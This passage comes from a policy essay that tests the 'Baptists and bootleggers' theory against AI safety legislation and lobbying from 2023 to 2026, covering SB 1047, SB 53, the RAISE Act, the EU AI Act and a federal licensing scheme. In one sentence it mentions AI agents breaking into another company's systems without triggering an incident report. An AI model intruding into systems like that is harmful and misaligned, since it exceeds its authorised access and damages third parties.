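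Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of AI companies, also backed licensing. He wanted a safety review before any wide release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration requires for medicines. He did not run a frontier lab, which makes him the clearest Baptist at the hearing. The third witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, opposed a new agency. She wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, though she conceded that some tools might need a licence.

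In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for an AI law with a licensing regime under an independent oversight body (Inside Privacy, 2023). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, endorsed it at a hearing four days later. He called licences "indispensable" in high-risk situations (Quartz, 2023).

The best evidence for P2 in this episode is Smith's written testimony, *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023). It proposed that AI systems controlling critical infrastructure, such as the power grid, should run only in licensed data centres, and that developers of highly capable models should have to use licensed cloud providers. Microsoft is one of the world's largest cloud providers and could expect to get a licence, so such a law would have steered customers towards Microsoft and a few similar companies, such as Amazon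 and Google, which could have qualified just as easily. It would have hurt small cloud companies and perhaps developers that run models on their own machines.

Smith's safety reason for the clause was that a licensed operator could shut down a system when its other safeguards failed. He also said few AI systems yet had that kind of control over infrastructure. Still, Yandle advised people to look for this sort of technical provision, and a company that stood to gain had written it into its own proposal.

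Blumenthal hoped to pass a law by the end of 2023, but neither chamber voted on a licensing bill that year or the next. In July 2024 OpenAI endorsed three Senate bills, but the one closest to safety regulation would only have given a permanent legal basis to the government's AI Safety Institute, which wrote voluntary standards. Fortune (2025) reported that by May 2025 Altman was telling senators that American AI should not be "slowed down" by ill-considered rules. At the same hearing, he said it would be disastrous to require developers to get government approval before releasing a model.

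Licensing fits P1, since Microsoft and OpenAI both asked for a licensing requirement that they expected to apply to them. It fits P2 in Microsoft's case, but the fit is doubtful in OpenAI's. P3, that firms want limits on their competitors and not on the whole industry, is hard to judge. A licence requirement for the most powerful future models would have applied to OpenAI before almost anyone else, and would have helped it only if rivals had more trouble getting a licence.

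The evidence counts against P4, because licensing had moral and commercial backers as well as sponsors from both parties, yet it did not become law. A defender of the model could answer that OpenAI, which reported spending only about $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023, never paid for the political work that Yandle expects of a bootlegger. That is a reasonable defence of P4, but it weakens the case for P1. If OpenAI made no real effort to get a licensing law, its testimony is weak evidence of what it wanted.

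### OpenAI and Mistral in Brussels

The EU's AI Act places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used freedom of information requests to find out what OpenAI had wanted from the act. In June 2022, three OpenAI employees told European Commission officials they were worried that the act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. That September, the company sent officials a seven-page white paper making the same case.

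In the paper, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system, though customers could put it to high-risk uses. It asked legislators to drop an amendment that would have classed systems as high-risk if they produced text or images that people could mistake for human work. OpenAI thought requiring labels on such material would be enough. It wanted exemptions for some uses in schools and workplaces, such as drafting exam questions for a teacher to review. It also wanted to update models quickly for safety reasons without waiting for a lengthy official assessment.

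OpenAI got much of this in the version of the AI Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023. It no longer contained the amendment, and it put powerful general-purpose models in their own category with fewer duties. OpenAI said that it supported the new category and had written the paper because policymakers asked for its views.

Critics have used the paper to argue that OpenAI wanted regulation in public and fought it in private. The dates weaken that charge, because OpenAI wrote the paper eight months before Altman's Senate testimony and two months before it released ChatGPT, and could have changed its mind. Altman also objected openly to the EU's AI Act. In the month he testified, he told reporters in London that he had "a lot" of criticisms of it and that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply, a threat he soon withdrew. Wanting licences for very powerful future models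 is also consistent with opposing heavy duties on GPT-3.

Daniel Leufer, an analyst at the campaign group Access Now, told Perrigo that OpenAI boasted about its safety measures but rejected proposals to make them the legal minimum. He was accusing OpenAI of hypocrisy, but his account is also evidence that the company was not behaving like a bootlegger, because it opposed a requirement that could have raised its rivals' costs.

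OpenAI, Microsoft and Google tried to move costs onto other companies by arguing that the strictest duties should fall on businesses that apply a model to a high-risk use, rather than on the model's developer. This would have helped the three companies at the expense of their customers, as in the game-theory model of Laufer and colleagues. It would not have kept out new labs, because they would have been spared the same duties.

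One of those new labs was Mistral, a Paris start-up founded in 2023 that released open-weight models. It argued that the act should regulate uses of AI, not the underlying models. Its advisers included Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs and a Mistral shareholder. In November 2023, during the final negotiations, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for general-purpose models with codes of conduct that would carry no penalties at first. The French government wanted a European competitor to the American labs, and strict rules might have hurt Mistral before it could become one.

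The negotiators agreed on binding rules in December. All developers of general-purpose models must document how the models work and publish a summary of their training data, though open-source developers are exempt from some of the paperwork. The act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. Mistral's models at the time fell below that threshold. Developers of systemic-risk models must also test them for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The heaviest duties therefore fell on the largest developers, although in Andreessen's account those companies should have been writing the law.

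The AI Act is mostly evidence against the model on P1, because OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did not campaign for strict rules, although OpenAI accepted a lighter category once legislators had created it. The Act doesn't support the model on P2 or P3 either, because the relief these companies wanted would have applied to their competitors too. Mistral's opposition does fit the model, in which newcomers are the victims.

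Whether P4 holds depends on who counts as a bootlegger. Groups that wanted strong rules for general-purpose models, including the Future of Life Institute, got them over the objections of the biggest labs and three governments. If the labs were the only possible bootleggers, the law passed with moral support alone. But publishers and musicians' organisations had also lobbied for the rules on training data, which would help them demand payment. They meet Yandle's definition of a bootlegger, though Andreessen had others in mind. The act may also be less durable than P4 requires. AI Accountability Lab reports that the Commission adopted the industry's call to "simplify" the law before it had fully taken effect.

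### What experts said about company influence

Kevin Wei of the RAND Corporation conducted 17 interviews for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* in January and February 2024, soon after the European deal. He interviewed congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and were mostly about US policy. He did not approach anyone then working for a company that developed general-purpose models. Wei showed the interviewees a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

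Experts in 15 interviews named agenda-setting, which means steering officials towards some questions and away from others. For example, companies warned that regulation would mean losing the race with China, or published voluntary commitments that legislators might treat as the starting point for a law. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews, and influence over academic research in 10. These counts partly reflect the list that Wei showed interviewees, so they are better evidence that a method was used than of how much it mattered.

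Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two were sceptical. One thought AI developers had not yet made enough money from their products to be interested in regulatory barriers. The other said such barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. A former congressional staffer, however, described something close to bootlegging, in which a large company asks lawmakers to require what it already does so that its competitors have to catch up. Most interviewees did not think the industry had captured US AI policy.

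Wei and colleagues also write that many companies were much less supportive of regulation in private than in public. They cite press reports, including Perrigo's article, so their claim does not independently confirm what he found. Their sample was small and contained no company lobbyists, who would know most about private requests.

The AI Accountability Lab's study of 100 news articles supports the same conclusion. The most common argument its researchers found for giving the industry what it wanted was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15. Neither argument would do much to help a company seeking a regulatory barrier. But news coverage is a poor record of lobbying. The researchers found lobbying in 40 percent of the 25 articles from their own collection and in only 3 percent of the 75 they had sampled systematically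 from Reuters.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tests one method of influence, giving officials more technical information than they can assess. The study analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of equal length, those from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as those from businesses. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little sign of companies capturing regulators through comments alone. However, they excluded reports attached to the comments, where a company trying to overwhelm officials would probably put most of its technical information. They also did not measure whether the comments changed any rule. The study provides little evidence about lobbying of legislators, which is how companies fought the California bill.

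### SB 1047

SB 1047 is the fullest early test of the model because it reached a governor's desk and most of the large developers had to take a position on it. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced it in February 2024. Its sponsors were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice (now Encode) and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it.

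In its final form the bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It also covered some versions of those models that another company had spent more than $10 million adapting. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year, and be able to shut down every copy of a model under their control. They would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state.

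The bill's liability rules covered "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. A developer had to take reasonable care to prevent its model from causing or enabling such a harm. If it failed and the harm occurred or was imminent, the state attorney general could sue for damages and penalties.

The bill did not resemble a rule that a bootlegger would design. Its thresholds exempted nearly all start-ups, developers wrote their own safety plans, and the largest companies had the most to lose in court. Martin Casado of a16z nevertheless called it a classic case of Baptists and bootleggers.

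OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, California state senator Scott Wiener's AI safety bill. In an August 2024 letter to Wiener, OpenAI's Jason Kwon wrote that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and that Congress should make such rules. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise a single provision of the bill, and that OpenAI had already promised to do the kind of safety testing it required. Meta said that the liability rules would discourage developers from releasing open models. Meta's opposition fits the Baptists and bootleggers model, because the company gave its AI models away and a law that favoured closed labs would have hurt it. The opposition from OpenAI and Google does not fit, because both sold access to closed AI models and the theory predicts that they would welcome such a law.

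In July, Anthropic told legislators that it would support the bill if they dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and focused on punishing companies that caused catastrophes, with much less enforcement beforehand. In August, the legislature removed the agency and limited the penalties that could be imposed before any harm occurred. Dario Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom, without quite endorsing the bill, that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain of this. The changes Anthropic sought made the bill less demanding for every covered developer and put no new burden on smaller ones.

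Elon Musk gave SB 1047 the clearest support of anyone who owned a large lab. He wrote on X in late August that California should probably pass the bill, although he called it a tough decision. The bill would have covered the models his company xAI was training. It would also have put the same duties on OpenAI, which xAI was trying to catch up with, so it is hard to see what advantage Musk would have gained. More than 100 current and former employees of the leading labs also urged Newsom to sign the bill, including some whose employers opposed it.

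The state Senate had passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May, and the Assembly approved it by a large majority in August. Several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, publicly opposed it. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether the system was used in a risky setting.

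Newsom's first reason for vetoing the bill, that it left out smaller models, is hard to reconcile with the view that safety laws exist to crush start-ups. A law that met his objection might have covered far more small developers.

SB 1047 counts against the first three predictions. P1 did not fail completely, because Musk supported the bill and Anthropic leaned towards it, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Contrary to P2, no lab is known to have asked for a lower threshold or a licence. The opponents wanted no law at all from California, which goes against P3 because it would have left their competitors as free as they were.

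### Two replies from defenders of the model

One reply is that a company can want regulation and still oppose a particular bill. This is a good argument, because a frontier lab would probably gain from licensing and lose from liability. A bootlegger would therefore have supported the Blumenthal-Hawley framework in 2023 and opposed SB 1047 in 2024, as OpenAI did. In August 2024, OpenAI also endorsed another California bill, AB 3211, which would have required labels and hidden marks on AI-generated images and other media. Critics said that open-weight developers could not comply, because users could remove the marks. If they were right, the bill would have hurt OpenAI's open-weight competitors. AB 3211 died without a final vote in the state Senate.

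However, the labs had a chance to ask for something closer to licensing and did not take it. Early versions of SB 1047 included a state agency for frontier models, and a company that wanted licensing could have asked legislators to let that agency issue licences. Anthropic instead asked them to remove the agency from the bill. OpenAI could say that it wanted a federal agency rather than a Californian one, which is consistent with P5, but it was not pressing Congress for a licensing agency in 2024 either.

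SB 1047 had many Baptists and few bootleggers, and it failed, as P4 predicts. Defenders can also cite this in the model's favor, but they must then give up the accusation that made the model popular among investors. If the bill failed for lack of bootleggers, Casado was wrong to call it a bootleggers' bill, and the people who campaigned for it were not providing cover for OpenAI or Google.

The veto isn't strong evidence for P4 either, since simpler theories also predict it. Under Stigler's theory, which needs no Baptists, the companies that opposed SB 1047 would also have had the advantage, because they had far more at stake than the average voter. The bill also came closer to becoming law than P4 would suggest, since both chambers passed it despite opposition from most of the industry. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same senator, and this time Anthropic endorsed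 it.

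## What the safety laws of 2025 and 2026 contain

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act that December, and Governor J.B. Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026. Readers can now check these laws for the provisions Yandle warned about: permits that keep newcomers out, rules that prescribe a technology, and lighter treatment for existing companies.

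The three laws share most of their wording, including SB 53's thresholds of 10^26 training operations and $500 million in yearly revenue. A company above the training threshold is a "frontier developer", but most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which are above both thresholds. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework describing how it tests for and reduces catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model helping to make a weapon such as a biological one, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without human supervision, or escaping its developer's control.

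| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Duties of large developers | Safety framework, risk summaries for new models, regular reports on internal use | Same | Same, plus a yearly outside audit |
| Duties of smaller frontier developers | Short report on each new model, incident reports | Same | Same |
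| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration | None | Every two years, with a fee | Every year, with a fee |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### Permits, prescribed methods and old models

None of these states requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. New York comes closest. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that amended the RAISE Act, bars large developers from building or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs. But the statement covers only matters such as the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the law sets no safety test. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is 0.07 percent of revenue for a company with $500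 million in annual revenue. Illinois adopted the same requirement, with yearly renewal, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The requirement creates a register of companies and would not stop a competitor from entering the market.

New York will charge developers a fee to cover "pro rata shares" of the cost of running the office, but the law doesn't define the shares. Equal shares would fall hardest on the smallest developers, while shares in proportion to revenue would not. A lab that wanted to burden smaller rivals would argue for equal shares when the office writes its rules.

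The laws also don't prescribe a technology, unlike Congress's scrubber requirement. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reprints the California statute, which requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, including risk thresholds, outside testing and the security of model weights. Another is the use of "industry-consensus best practices", which the biggest labs do much to define. For now a developer only has to explain how it takes those practices into account, but if officials or courts came to treat them as compulsory, the biggest labs would in effect be writing a specification standard for everyone else.

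Existing models get slightly better treatment, because a developer has to publish a transparency report only when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A model that was on sale before the law took effect needs no report. The scrubber rule also exempted old plants, but a power station runs for decades. The leading AI labs replace their main models several times a year, so the exemption helped them very little and soon stopped covering their main models.

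Where the laws treat companies unequally, they mostly favour the smaller ones, which few bootleggers would ask for. A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less need only publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. The main fines in California and New York apply only to large developers. California's legislature planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would widen access to computing power, though the plan depends on later funding. From 2027, a state department must recommend changes to the California law's definitions each year so that it keeps covering well-resourced companies at the frontier.

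Illinois's audit clause is the provision most likely to benefit someone financially. From 2028, every large developer has to hire an independent auditor each year, and neither company may have a financial interest in the other. The Senate's version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also requires auditors to have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Few firms have that experience, so those that do may be able to charge high fees, though the law doesn't require state accreditation, which could permanently shut out new auditors. The expense would burden big labs less than mid-sized ones.

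The state laws count against the model on P2, the prediction that firms press for details that burden entrants. No large lab is known to have asked for the registration or audit clauses as a barrier, and the exemptions for small developers are further evidence against P2. Both clauses could still develop into something a bootlegger would like, and New York's regulator can add reporting duties.

### Who supported the state laws

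After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom appointed a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended more transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener's SB 53 put much of this into law and dropped SB 1047's liability rules, shutdown requirement and compulsory audits.

The bill's official supporters look like Baptists. California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) lists 48 as of 9 September 2025, including the bill's sponsors, which are Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project. The list also includes the Future of Life Institute, the Midas Project, several trade unions and a few small technology companies, such as the AI start-up Elicit. No frontier lab appears, although Anthropic had announced its support the day before. The eight listed opponents are all business groups, among them TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the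 Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon.

OpenAI did not endorse the bill. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law adopted a small part of this idea by allowing the state to accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting. OpenAI and Meta both spoke well of the law after Newsom signed it. Collin McCune of a16z said the law took some account of start-ups' needs but still risked entrenching the biggest companies, because it regulated how developers build models.

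New York's RAISE Act was more contentious. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with support from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but Anjney Midha, then a partner at a16z, argued that it would only hurt the United States. Jack Clark of Anthropic also had doubts. He worried, among other things, that multimillion-dollar fines for technical infractions would threaten smaller companies, a concern that is hard to reconcile with the role Sacks later gave Anthropic.

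Hochul signed the act only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced much of the text with California's, including the coverage thresholds. They also removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final law also omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections found in earlier drafts. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result.

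Before the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the bill had the approval of both labs and broad bipartisan support, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*.

P1 therefore does much better here than it did in 2024. At least two companies that these laws regulate supported them, and one endorsed the first law before it passed. But the companies' support grew as the duties shrank, so it is stronger evidence that the laws were a light burden than that the companies wanted to be regulated.

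The state laws also fit P4, the prediction that rules need both moral and commercial backers. SB 1047 had little commercial support and failed, whereas SB 53 had Anthropic's endorsement and passed. But the bill changed along with the coalition, so this is not a clean test. Newsom may have signed SB 53 because Anthropic supported it, or because it required so little that opponents had less to object to. New York's case has the same problem, since the governor reduced the bill's requirements before she signed it. None of the three laws is old enough to show whether the coalition can make a rule last.

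### One standard, built by the states

Under P5, both kinds of backer prefer a single national statute. OpenAI has sought uniform rules through state laws. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the company endorsed the three states' shared framework as the foundation of a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". Connecticut has borrowed the 10^26-operation and $500 million thresholds for its own whistleblower rules, according to Wilson Sonsini.

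This supports the part of P5 about uniformity, though a company can want uniform rules just to save on legal costs. The laws themselves provide for a federal replacement. California and New York let a developer meet their incident-reporting duties by following federal rules that are at least as strict. Illinois goes further, but only if the federal rules also require independent audits. A lab could not use the Illinois clause to escape audits through a weak federal law, though Congress could still override the state law entirely.

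The other half of P5, that Baptists help to police the rules, has less support. Yandle was thinking of environmental groups that sue companies over technical violations. Under these laws, only the attorneys general can seek the main penalties, and the New York and Illinois laws expressly rule out private lawsuits. Members of the public can still report incidents, and campaigners can complain in the press. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's own framework had promised, which OpenAI denied. The accusation fits the prediction in a small way, but Yandle expected such enforcement to protect the firms that a statute favours, and this accusation was aimed at one of the biggest labs.

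### Did the labs get the law they wanted?

A critic could accept all of this and still argue that the largest labs won, because they already published safety frameworks and a law requiring them added almost no burden. Legislators in California and New York wrote in their official findings that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the practice of publishing them. The Secure AI Project and its allies used this to argue for the requirements, telling senators that the duties were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". A developer can comply with part of the law by publishing a system card, the technical report that most labs already release with a new model.

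The objection is right that Anthropic sacrificed little by endorsing SB 53, so the endorsement is not proof of the company's sincerity. Whether the law also gave Anthropic an advantage depends on which competitors it forced to do more. Start-ups below the threshold of $500 million in annual revenue were exempt from nearly everything, which leaves large developers whose reporting had been patchy. A congressional staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues described companies seeking this kind of rule, which makes rivals catch up. That is a real advantage, but the reporting costs are too small to drive a rival of that size out of business.

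Protection from stricter laws would be more valuable to the labs. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett argued in 2000 that companies sometimes regulate themselves so that legislators won't. A light statute could work the same way if a lab could point to it whenever someone proposed a stricter one. That would be a serious criticism of the labs, but start-ups would also benefit from avoiding stricter laws, so the statute wouldn't give the labs a cartel.

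There is some evidence against even this version. Illinois added audits and a shorter reporting deadline to California's template, and OpenAI and Anthropic still approved. A company that saw SB 53 as the most it would ever accept would be expected to object. But the audits don't start until 2028, which leaves Congress time to override them, and OpenAI, which is interested in making the template a national standard, may want regulation to stop there. The labs' responses to the next bill that goes further will be better evidence than their approval of this one.

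Another Illinois bill, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have been more generous to developers. As introduced that February, it would have freed a developer from liability for critical harms if the developer had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A careless but not reckless developer that enabled $1 billion of damage might have to pay under ordinary negligence law, but this bill would have protected it if it had published the two documents. By contrast, the duties in the enacted Californian and New York laws don't relieve anyone of obligations under other laws.

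The weakness of the state laws is probably a bigger problem for the public than for the labs' competitors. Each company writes the framework it must obey and may rewrite it at any time, as Anthropic did with its voluntary policy in February 2026, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The definition of an incident is also narrow. California's clause on loss of control over a model applies only if someone dies or is injured, which helps to explain how AI agents could break into another company's systems in 2026 without triggering a report. One would expect these flaws from legislators who were anxious not to burden the industry.

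### Europe's code and its postponed rules

The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 offers one way to meet them. The code's safety chapter applies only to the most powerful models and, much like SB 53, calls for a written framework, risk assessments and incident reports. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act.

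The signatures are weak evidence for P1. The duties applied to these companies whether they signed or not, and a company that didn't sign had to find another way to show that it was complying. A signature therefore shows how a lab preferred to demonstrate compliance, but not whether it wanted the rule. The signatures also don't match the usual division between closed labs and open-weight developers, because Mistral signed and Meta did not.

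The AI Act contains one of Yandle's marks, which is lighter treatment for existing products. Developers of general-purpose models that were already on the market in August 2025 got two more years to bring them into compliance, while new models had to comply immediately. The exemption is stronger for high-risk systems, because those already in use when the duties begin escape most of the duties until someone significantly changes the design. A supplier with an established product could leave it unchanged for years while a newcomer paid for full compliance. This is much closer to the scrubber rule than anything in the American state laws, although it favours sellers of recruitment or credit-scoring software more than frontier labs.

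In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the act. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, partly granted this request. It moved the main start date for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and the date for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission said the delay was needed because the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

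The postponement partly supports P4. The high-risk duties had strong moral backing but few companies visibly supported them, and they were delayed by 12 to 16 months before most had taken effect. The rules for general-purpose models, which the biggest labs had come to accept, stayed in force. But the delay also gives established suppliers longer to put products on the market before the duties begin. This can protect them even if none of them asked for a barrier, and the companies that requested the delay presented it as relief from regulation.

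### The licensing system nobody admits to wanting

The American government eventually created something close to a licensing system for frontier models, under a president who had promised to deregulate AI. The immediate cause was Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking.

White House officials drafted an executive order under which developers could give the government early access to their most powerful models. Lawfare reports that the White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours before it was due to start, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders. Some critics feared that a voluntary review would turn into mandatory licensing. The order Trump signed on 2 June cut the access period from 90 days to 30 and included a statement that it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or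 permitting requirement". A forum post, *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, nevertheless called it a major win for safety-minded officials and a loss for Sacks's wing.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. In practice, the public lost access to both models for 19 days, until 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Altman called this "bad news". The administration approved a wide release on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

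Adam Conner, who wrote that article, returned to the subject in October in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The framework had still not been published, and he pointed out that outsiders did not know which models it covered or who could see it. People with very different politics agree with him about the label. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called the order an involuntary licensing regime in practice. The journalist Timothy Lee, in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026), thought GPT-5.6 showed that officials had not merely singled out Anthropic. Others doubt that the system has a firm legal basis. Just Security noted that the executive order relied on no statute that would permit compulsory licensing.

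The government's first use of its new power took Anthropic's two best models off sale, while its competitors went on selling theirs. If Anthropic had spent years scaring officials into giving it a protected market, as Sacks claimed, the strategy worked very badly. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* acknowledges that Anthropic had some part in this, because it had argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. But Transformer called the result the worst version of licensing, arbitrary and applied after the fact, and suspected that officials were continuing their feud with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. OpenAI, which had asked for a licensing agency in 2023, now said that the process should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

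A defender of the model could reply that the benefits to bootleggers may come later. Waiting 30 days with nothing to sell could cost a newcomer far more than any of the state laws would. A newcomer also has fewer allies in Washington, and it can't easily find out in advance whether its model will need a review, because officials decide that through a classified benchmark, as Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* explains. California's law, by contrast, requires the state to consider whether developers can tell beforehand whether they are covered. A weaker reply is that bootleggers sometimes misjudge what they ask for, which is surely true but makes the charge against them untestable, because it would hold whether or not they benefited.

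The federal system contains the entry barrier described in P2, but there is no good evidence that a lab pressed for it. Rules can protect incumbents by accident, and incumbents can come to like them, as banks apparently did with Dodd-Frank. The bootlegger theory will have a strong case if OpenAI and Anthropic lobby to keep secret approvals when Congress offers clear public rules instead.

Public choice theory offers a simpler explanation for the events of June 2026, one that needs no bootlegger. The economist Fred McChesney argued in 1987 that politicians can gain by threatening to impose costs on a business as well as by selling favours. An official who can delay a product worth billions has a lot of influence over the company that makes it, even without asking for anything. Conner worries about this kind of abuse, such as a president holding back one company's model while approving a competitor's.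 There is no public evidence that anyone demanded a payment or a favour in return for approving Fable or GPT-5.6. Officials may simply have been frightened by the hacking risk and badly prepared for it, which is how Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, interpreted their "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

The federal controls give P1 little support, since neither lab endorsed them in the form they took. They barely test P4, because no legislature passed them and a later president could withdraw the order. For P5, the controls are national but leave the state laws in place, so the labs are now subject to both. The framework also leaves out open models, including Chinese ones such as Kimi K3 and Qwen, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A closed American lab free to design the system would surely have covered those models first.

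## Who paid for AI politics in the 2026 US midterms

Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety rules and is linked to three super PACs. OpenAI's president and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz financed the main opposing super PACs. A company that pays moral campaigners fits the cooperative pattern in Yandle's model. The economist Jason Shogren worked out when such a payment makes business sense.

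### When it pays to fund a moral campaign

*The optimal subsidization of Baptists by bootleggers* (Shogren, 1990) found that a profit-seeking group should give some money to public-interest campaigners, except under certain conditions. The campaigners then provide a "moral smoke screen", because outsiders can't easily tell how much of the lobbying serves the public and how much serves the donor. Shogren concluded that economists may well underestimate how much effort goes into seeking profit through politics.

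This invented example uses a simple contest of the kind studied by Gordon Tullock, whose work on rent seeking Shogren cites. Suppose a rule would be worth $100 million to a firm. Opponents spend $25 million against it, campaigners have raised $5 million for it, and its chance of passing equals the supporters' share of all the money spent, which is one in six. If the firm gives the campaigners $20 million, the chance rises to one in two. That increases the firm's expected gain by about $33 million, which is more than the $20 million it gave.

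The firm could instead lobby in its own name. If voters' distrust made each of its dollars half as effective, its best option would be to spend about $11 million, which would raise the chance to 29 percent. After that spending, it would expect to keep about $19 million, compared with $30 million if it paid the campaigners and $17 million if it did nothing.

In the same example, each dollar the firm gives beyond $20 million brings it less than a dollar in return. The firm would do best to give nothing if the campaigners had already raised $25 million themselves, or if the rule were worth less than $36 million to it. The formula leaves out two other limits on the gift. Voters may stop trusting the campaigners if they learn who paid them, and the campaigners may use the money to push for a stricter rule than the firm wanted.

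### Leading the Future

The super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025. Its stated purpose, quoted in Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge*, is "identifying, maintaining, and growing pro-AI candidates". The PAC passes money to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. In mid-October 2026, a fourth committee, Building the Future, started running ads for candidates who favour data centres.

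Two investors and one married couple supplied nearly all of the network's disclosed money. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker by the writer Molly White, lists their gifts. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $12.5 million on 22 August 2025 and another $12.5 million on 11 February 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million on 12 September 2025. Smaller donors included the AI company Perplexity, which gave $100,000, and the investor Ron Conway, who gave $500,000.

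Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Leading the Future then received no donations in the third quarter of 2026. Brockman had withdrawn a further $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, and an aide said Conway regretted donating at all.

### The safety committees and Anthropic's share

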